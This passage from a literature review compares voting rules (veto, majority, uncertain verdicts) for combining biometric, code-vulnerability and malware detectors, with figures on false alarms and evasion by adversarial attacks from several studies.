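A perfect copy is an extreme assumption, so Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues, in *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems*, simulated worse ones. They assumed that forged traits have an average score of

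αμ_G + (1 − α)μ_I,

where μ_G and μ_I are the averages for genuine users and impostors, and adjusted the spread of the scores in the same way. At α = 0, the forgery is no better than the impostor's own finger, and at α = 1 it is perfect. Their data were scores for 517 people from two face-recognition programs and one fingerprint program, which they paired in four ways.

In one pairing, the threshold was set so that the system accepted 1% of impostors who forged nothing. It accepted more than half of those who forged a fingerprint once α exceeded about 0.15. A forgery could therefore be much closer to a stranger's finger than to the victim's and still work half the time. Forging the face helped less, but a good enough forgery still pushed false acceptances above 10%.

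Akhtar and colleagues attribute the difference to the fingerprint scores, which separated genuine users from impostors better than the face scores did. A forged fingerprint therefore had more influence and left only the less reliable face check to stop the impostor. Salman and colleagues' majority vote had the same weakness, failing most often when the attacker fooled ssdeep, its most sensitive member.

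These results come from simulated scores, not from forged fingers or faces, and they don't mean that a single check is safer. *Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems* (2011) simulated forgeries of varying quality against three other rules, which added the scores, multiplied them or combined them by Bayes' theorem. It reports that the combined systems became much more vulnerable under attack but were still usually more robust than single checks.

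Rodrigues and colleagues proposed two rules that also consider each sample's quality and how hard each trait is to forge. Both resisted forgeries better than the traditional rules. A system can also add a detector that checks whether the finger or face is alive and can reject a user on its own. However, such detectors sometimes mistake real fingers for fakes. Akhtar and colleagues cite an average error rate of about 15% for the best fingerprint detectors of the time, which would lock out many genuine users.

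### Three noisy vulnerability detectors

A vulnerability detector reads source code and predicts whether it contains a security flaw. An attacker might want to slip a flawed function into a public project and exploit it later. Rath, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *NATGVD*, rewrote such functions without changing what they did, for example by turning a "while" loop into a "for" loop or reversing a condition and swapping its two branches. The attacker saw only the detectors' verdicts. All the rewritten code compiled, and the researchers checked by hand that a sample of 100 files still behaved the same.

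Rath and colleagues attacked three detectors of flawed code, Devign, ReVeal and ReGVD, which all represent code as a graph of connected parts. Of the flawed functions each detector had caught, the attack got 33.3% past Devign, 53.0% past ReVeal and 36.0% past ReGVD. They then combined the three detectors by majority vote and reported that evasion fell to 16.9%.

The 16.9% figure isn't directly comparable with the other three. A function counted as evading a single detector if any of its rewritten versions passed. The vote was tested on 13,870 rewritten versions that had already fooled at least one detector, and 16.9% appears to be the share of these that also passed the majority. If so, about 83% had fooled only one detector, which is good evidence that the attacks transferred poorly. But it doesn't show how many functions an attacker could get past the vote by trying several versions of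 each. If every version that had fooled a detector independently had a 16.9% chance of passing the vote, at least one of ten would pass 84% of the time. Versions of the same function are not independent, so the true figure is probably lower.

The vote also raised 55.9% more false alarms than ReGVD alone, and Rath and colleagues warn that this could make it unacceptable in practice.

Majority voting reliably suppresses false alarms only when most of the members raise few of them. Suppose that three independent detectors flag 20%, 40% and 50% of harmless functions. The formula for unequal members gives a majority vote a false-alarm rate of 30%, which is 1.5 times the lowest individual rate. The two detectors with higher rates outvote the third whenever they both flag a harmless function, and correlated errors would make this happen more often. A veto would raise even more false alarms.

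A more varied ensemble might have worked better. All three members relied on program graphs, which Rath and colleagues designed their rewrites to change. Their attack on LineVul, a detector outside the ensemble that processes code as plain text, succeeded only about 2% of the time. However, LineVul was trained on different code, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

When Rath and colleagues retrained the ReGVD detector with rewritten functions added to its training data, evasion fell from 47.5% to 7.5% on a small test set of 40 functions. The test used the same kinds of rewriting as the training, so new kinds might still evade detection. Similarly, strengthening the individual networks in Li and Li's Android ensemble made much more difference than combining them.

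### Where these fields agree with the malware results

As in the malware studies, when an attack targeted one member of an ensemble, enough of the others often still detected it for a vote to catch it. In both fields, though, researchers rarely tested an attack designed to beat the vote itself. The main exception here is Biggio and colleagues' simulated spammer, which got a large share of its spam past a veto by removing a single feature.

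Salman and colleagues' majority vote raised very few false alarms, while Rath and colleagues' vote raised more false alarms than one of its own members. The difference comes from how many members rarely raised false alarms. If two of three members rarely do, the majority vote rarely does either, however many the third raises. Salman and colleagues had two such members, MalConv and ssdeep. With only one, the other two can outvote it and raise a false alarm.

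## How many false alarms does a veto cause in practice, and can they be reduced?

A veto flags at least as many harmless files as the member with the most false alarms, so its false alarm rate depends mainly on which detectors it includes. Salman and colleagues' veto flagged 40 of 101 harmless programs, mostly because of one bad detector. Two other groups reported false alarm rates between about 20% and 35% for their vetoes.

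### Three scareware detectors

The most direct comparison of veto and majority voting is *Comparative Analysis of Voting Schemes for Ensemble-based Malware Detection* (2013), by Shahzad and Lavesson, who had proposed their veto in 2012. The paper adds a third rule, the trust-based veto. They used 250 harmless programs and 250 pieces of scareware, which tries to frighten people into paying for useless software. Nobody altered the scareware to evade detection. They reduced each program to sequences of operation codes (basic instructions such as "add" or "jump"), built three sets of features from these sequences and trained three learning algorithms on them.

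The first two results below are for the plain veto and the majority vote, both with one learner for each feature set. Recall is the detection rate, and precision is the share of alarms that are real. The false-alarm counts follow from recall and precision.

| Rule | Recall | Precision | False alarms on 250 harmless programs | Same rate, per million harmless programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.895 | 0.986 | about 3 | 12,000 |
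| Veto | 0.992 | 0.818 | 55 | 220,000 |
| Trust-based veto | 0.940 | 0.922 | about 20 | 80,000 |

The veto caught about 24 more malicious programs than the majority and raised about 52 more false alarms. A detector that flags 22% of harmless programs is useless on an ordinary computer, where almost no programs are malicious, though the trade-off may look tolerable when half of them are.

The published tables are also inconsistent with the veto rule. A veto ensemble raises every false alarm that any of its members raises, yet the one with 55 false alarms had a member with 66. Three of the four veto ensembles have this problem. Perhaps the members' figures came from separate training runs, or the ensembles did not apply a plain veto to the same predictions. If the member's count is right, a true veto would have raised at least 66 false alarms, and its precision could not have exceeded 79% even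 if it had caught all the scareware.

The direction of the result is believable, since a veto must catch at least as many attacks as a majority vote of the same members and raise at least as many false alarms. The size of the difference is not reliable, and the veto probably caused more false alarms than the table shows.

### Thirty-seven neural networks

Marques and colleagues had more data. They tested every combination of up to ten of their 37 networks on 1,925 malicious and 2,141 harmless programs, again with no attacker. These are averages over all combinations of each size:

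| Members | Malware detected by a veto | Harmless programs flagged under unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% | 17.5% |
| 3 | 69.7% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 75.5% | 6.8% |
| 10 | 83.4% | 3.8% |

Each rule reduced the error it is meant to reduce but greatly increased the other. Majority voting was disappointing, because its typical accuracy stayed at about 69% however many networks voted. It mainly made the combinations more alike, with fewer very poor ones and fewer excellent ones.

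The networks raised too many false alarms for any veto to work well. The two with the fewest flagged 6.8% and 7.8% of harmless programs, so any veto of two or more networks would flag at least 7.8%. Those two networks also detected only about a fifth of the malware.

The first author's doctoral thesis gives full counts for one group of three. From the figures in Magalhães Marques (2022), in *Using design diversity and optimal adjudication for detecting malicious web scraping*, the results for these networks, here called X, Y and Z, are:

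| | Malware detected | Harmless programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| X | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| Y | 89.9% | 27.4% |
| Z | 65.4% | 14.8% |
| Veto | 92.8% | 33.8% |
| Majority | 68.9% | 26.6% |
| Unanimity | 57.8% | 12.6% |

If the three networks had erred independently, the veto would have flagged 57% of harmless programs and the majority about 15%. Their false alarms overlapped heavily, so the veto flagged fewer harmless programs than that and the majority flagged more. The majority vote had almost as many false alarms as Y, the best detector in the group, and it missed 420 malicious programs that Y caught, because X and Z outvoted Y.

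### Dividing a false-alarm budget

The most obvious way to reduce a veto's false alarms is to raise each member's detection threshold. The veto's false-positive rate can't exceed the sum of its members' rates, so a defender who will accept a 1% rate can set the thresholds of five members so that each has a rate of at most 0.2%. PEberus, the competition winner, had to keep the combined false-positive rate of its components within a 1% cap.

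Each member then misses more malware. The malware it still detects is also closer to its threshold, so a smaller change is enough to evade that member. How much this matters depends on the attack. Suppose, as an artificial example, that five independent members give harmless files normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and give malicious files scores with the same spread around 3. Each system below flags 1% of harmless files. To reach that rate, each member can flag 0.2% of harmless files under a veto and 10.6% under a majority vote.

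| Malware detected | One member | Veto of five | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75.0% | 98.1% | 99.9% |
| Attacker lowers every score by 1 | 37.2% | 65.1% | 92.0% |
| Attacker silences three members and leaves two untouched | | 79.6% | 0% |

At the same false-positive rate, a majority vote works better than a veto against an attack that weakens all the members a little, because its members can use much lower thresholds. The veto is far better when the attack completely defeats some members but leaves the others unaffected. How well a real attack transfers between members determines which case it more closely resembles.

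The veto's 1% budget is also safer, because it holds however the members' false alarms overlap. The majority's 1% assumes that they are independent, and its false-alarm rate could reach 17.6% in the worst case. However, if the five members always voted alike, dividing the budget would only lower detection, because the veto would behave like one member with a 0.2% budget and detect 54.8% of the malware instead of 75%.

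A defender also needs enough harmless files to check such small rates. A member must raise no false alarms on about 1,500 of them to show with 95% confidence that its true rate is below 0.2%. No false alarms on Shahzad and Lavesson's 250 harmless programs would only have shown a rate below about 1.2%.

### Letting only some members decide alone

A noisy member causes fewer false alarms if its alarm counts only when another member agrees. In the earlier example of three independent detectors, A flags 0.1% of harmless files, B 0.5% and C 3%. If A can raise the alarm alone but B and C must agree, the system catches 981 of the 1,000 malicious files in a set of one million and raises about 1,150 false alarms. The plain veto caught 999 with about 35,800 false alarms, and the majority vote caught 974 with about 185.

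If all three detectors flag a file, the attacker has to fool two of them, as under a majority vote, but one of the two must now be A, the most precise detector.

Shahzad and Lavesson's trust-based veto, which has a similar aim, takes into account how trustworthy each member is instead of letting any member override the rest. It raised about 35 fewer false alarms than their plain veto but missed 13 more malicious programs. Its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 0.93, compared with 0.94 for the majority vote and 0.90 for the plain veto. However, it raised roughly seven times as many false alarms as the majority vote, a difference that would matter much more at a realistic base rate.

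They also did not test it against an attacker, who would presumably concentrate on the trusted members. Shahzad's thesis, *Automated Malware Detection and Classification Using Supervised Learning*, lists as a benefit of static analysis that present-day malware cannot evade it, but the team that got all 50 of its files past PEberus did evade static analysis.

Magalhães Marques took the idea further with a method called optimal adjudication. It looks at which members raised an alarm instead of how many did. Three members can produce eight patterns of votes, and the system raises an alarm on a pattern if doing so would have cost less in the past. Write γ for the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a missed detection. The aim is to minimise the expected cost per file,

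γ × P(false alarm) + P(miss).

For X, Y and Z, some of the patterns are surprising:

| Networks that raised an alarm | Malicious programs | Harmless programs | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y only | 420 | 28 | 94% |
| X and Y | 87 | 272 | 24% |
| All three | 1,112 | 270 | 80% |

An alarm from Y alone was stronger evidence of malware than alarms from all three, and if X also raised one, the program was more likely to be harmless. No k-of-n rule can use this information. With both kinds of error weighted equally, optimal adjudication detected 87.2% of the malware and flagged 16.1% of harmless programs, less than half the veto's false-alarm rate.

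Those figures flatter the method, because it chose its patterns using the same programs. For another three networks, Magalhães Marques chose the patterns on two-thirds of the data and reported counts for the remaining third. Combined with the networks' individual error rates, those counts give the result of every rule:

| Rule | Malware detected, of 652 | Harmless programs flagged, of 704 |
|---|---|---|
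| Best single network | 505 (77.5%) | 116 (16.5%) |
| Veto | 546 (83.7%) | 157 (22.3%) |
| Majority | 437 (67.0%) | 113 (16.1%) |
| Optimal adjudication | 520 (79.8%) | 116 (16.5%) |

The method clearly beat the majority vote here, but it caught only 15 more malicious programs than the best network did alone. Across all groups of three, it raised the median accuracy from 69% to 71%. With groups of five, the median rose to 76%.

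The combination of X, Y and Z also has a security problem that the accuracy figures don't measure. It flags a program when Y alone raises an alarm, but not when X and Y both do. An attacker whose file triggers only Y can therefore get it through by changing it so that X flags it too, which is probably easy, since X flags almost a third of harmless programs. A defender can prevent this by requiring that an extra alarm never cancels an existing one, but this reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary files.

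Which patterns of votes should raise an alarm also depends on how common malicious programs are. An alarm from Y alone was about 17 times as common among malicious programs as among harmless ones. That is strong evidence when the two kinds of program are equally common. If only one program in a thousand is malicious, the alarm is worth raising only when a miss is at least 60 times as harmful as a false alarm.

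With the same detectors and traffic, the best rule can change with the cost of a false alarm relative to a miss. Magalhães Marques also studied two detectors of automated web scraping at Amadeus, a travel technology company, where wrongly blocking a customer loses a sale and missing one scraper does little harm. On one set of traffic, a veto was best if a false alarm cost 12 to 32 times as much as a miss. Above that range, it was better to ignore alarms raised only by one particular detector. Below it, flagging everything was cheapest because most of the traffic came from bots.

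### Sending flagged files to a slower check

A file flagged by a veto can go to a more careful test before the final verdict, such as a sandbox run or an analyst's review. According to Magalhães Marques, analysing a program by running it usually takes around five minutes. The veto of A, B and C flags about 36,800 files in a million, so running them all would take roughly 3,100 hours of machine time.

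Suppose that the second check confirms 95% of the malware it receives and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless files, independently of the first detectors. The defender can send it every flagged file, or only those with a single alarm:

| System | Malicious files caught, of 1,000 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Veto, no second check | 999 | about 35,800 |
| Majority, no second check | 974 | about 185 |
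| Veto, then a second check of every flagged file | 949 | about 360 |
| Two alarms decide at once, and a lone alarm goes to the second check | 998 | about 540 |

Sending every flagged file to the second check is worse than a simple majority vote on both counts. The second check can clear a file that all three detectors flagged, so it loses 50 correct detections. Sending it only the files that a single detector flagged keeps nearly all of the veto's detections with under 2% of its false alarms. This saves little machine time, though, because most flagged files have only one alarm.

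The two designs also differ in how hard they are to evade. If the second check makes the final decision on every file, the attacker has to evade only that check, for example with malware that stays dormant in a sandbox. If the second check is used only for files flagged by exactly one detector, an attacker whose file triggers all three detectors has to evade either all three, or two of them and the second check.

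In practice, a second check will rarely be independent of the first. A harmless program that looks strange to the detectors may also look strange in a sandbox, in which case the 1% figure is too optimistic. The defender also has to decide whether to hold the file during those five minutes, which delays harmless files, or let it through, which gives malware time to act.

### Answering "uncertain" when the members split

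Smutz and Stavrou, in *When a Tree Falls* (2016), proposed giving the ensemble a third answer. If between 25% and 75% of the members vote "malicious", the system returns "uncertain" and leaves the file for further analysis. They measure agreement as

A = 2 × |v − 0.5|,

where v is the share of members voting "malicious". A unanimous vote gives 1 and an even split gives 0, and the default is to call a file uncertain when A is below 0.5.

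Smutz and Stavrou's main test used PDFrate, a random forest that detects malicious PDF documents. Its members are decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data and considering random subsets of the 202 features. Smutz and Stavrou collected 100,000 documents from a real network, 273 of them malicious. They also rebuilt a published attack called Mimicus, which adds decoy elements to a malicious document until it resembles harmless ones. In this attack, the attacker knew the features and the type of classifier but not the training data.

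Their results for different uncertain zones also show what a k-of-n rule with each threshold would have done:

| Trees that must vote "malicious" | Harmless documents flagged | Evasive documents caught, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Any tree (veto) | 46.4% | 100 |
| More than 10% | 1.30% | 100 |
| More than 25% | 0.51% | 93 |
| More than 40% | 0.25% | 69 |
| Half | 0.15% | 16 |
| At least 75% | 0.055% | 1 |

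All of these thresholds catch every ordinary malicious document in the set, so the strictest would look best in a test without an attacker. Against Mimicus, the strictest rule is nearly useless, and a majority is not much better. A veto over so many trees flags almost half of the harmless documents. Requiring more than a tenth of the trees to agree removes 97% of those false alarms and still catches every evasive document. This is the best measured evidence for a rule between veto and majority, but it comes from one detector and 100 altered files.

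With the default zone, PDFrate labelled 0.46% of harmless documents uncertain. It labelled 92% of evasive documents uncertain, 1% malicious and 7% harmless. In effect, the defender lowers the threshold to 25% but treats weak alarms differently from strong ones. The 100,000 documents would produce 783 files to examine, of which 273 are malicious. At five minutes per file, examining them would take about 65 hours of machine time.

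The protection shrank when attackers knew more. Against another version of PDFrate, whose training data are public, attackers who knew everything got 33% of their documents classified as harmless, and the other 67% were classified as uncertain. A majority vote would have classified 95% as harmless. Attackers who lacked the training data, the classifier or both got 2% to 10% classified as harmless.

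Disagreement among members doesn't help when they all lack the same evidence. In another attack, other researchers hid an entire malicious PDF inside a compressed part of a harmless one. PDFrate doesn't decompress such parts, so its two versions classified 93% and 81% of the files as harmless. Both versions easily recognised the hidden document once someone extracted it.

Smutz and Stavrou also asked what makes members disagree usefully. They built ensembles of 100 linear-style classifiers called support vector machines and gave each a random selection of features. The size of that selection mattered enormously:

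| Share of features each member sees | Harmless documents correctly passed, of 100 | Evasive documents flagged or left uncertain, of 100, in two attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 100 and 99 |
| 10% | 93 | 99 and 92 |
| 12.5% | 94 | 5 and 1 |

Members with too few features can't recognise a harmless document, but with slightly too many, one attack fools nearly all of them. The workable range looks narrow, and a defender who tuned the system only on unaltered files couldn't tell if it was outside that range. Training members on different documents but the same features did not help at all against these attacks.

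Uncertain verdicts caused more false alarms on Android apps. Smutz and Stavrou built a random forest from the data behind DREBIN, withholding one malware family at a time from its training. On average, the forest classified 75.2% of the unfamiliar malware as uncertain and 8.2% as malicious, while the original DREBIN detected 50.6%. But the forest also classified 4.5% of harmless apps as uncertain and 0.35% as malicious, compared with a false-positive rate of about 1% for DREBIN. Some of the improvement therefore came from flagging roughly five times as many harmless apps.

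Labelling the uncertain files and retraining on them can reduce later false alarms. Smutz and Stavrou took 10,000 further PDF documents, added the 200 that scored above 25% to the training data with correct labels, and retrained the public-data version of PDFrate. The number of harmless documents marked uncertain or malicious fell from 1,651 to 221. Labelling and adding all 10,000 reduced it only slightly further, to 187. Retraining also moved 14 malicious documents just below 50%, where a majority vote would have missed them, but they stayed in the uncertain zone.

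Whether an uncertain verdict stops an attacker depends on what the organisation does with the file. If it holds every uncertain file, the attacker has to fool three-quarters of the members instead of half. If its analysts are too busy and release the files, the uncertain verdict makes evasion no harder. An attacker could try to overload the analysts by sending large numbers of harmless but odd-looking files.

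### Recent systems that can decline to answer

Karbab (2026), in *Quantifiable Uncertainty*, applies the idea to language models. The system, MAGMA, translates a program into readable code and looks up similar pieces of known malware. Several runs of the same language model, with some randomness in each, then judge the evidence separately. MAGMA measures their disagreement by the entropy of the votes,

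H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the share voting "malicious". This is 0 for a unanimous vote, about 0.47 for nine votes to one and 1 for an even split. Above a set limit, the verdict is "uncertain".

Karbab reports that declining to judge files on which the runs disagree raised accuracy against evasion attempts by 4.2 percentage points and cut the false-positive rate by 4.0%. An attacker must then make the program look harmless and keep the runs in agreement. The threat model excludes sandbox detection and the heaviest forms of code disguise.

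Li and Hai found that repeated votes from one language model add almost nothing, which suggests that repeated runs may not disagree when they should. Runs that share a blind spot will agree on the wrong answer, and their low entropy will look like confidence.

A system can also raise its accuracy by refusing to classify more of the difficult files, so comparisons need to hold the number of refusals equal. *DRMD* (2025) trains a single malware detector to choose between "malicious", "harmless" and declining to decide, and it allows the competing methods as many refusals as its own detector made. It also tests three different penalties for a refusal and, like Smutz and Stavrou, uses the refused files for retraining.
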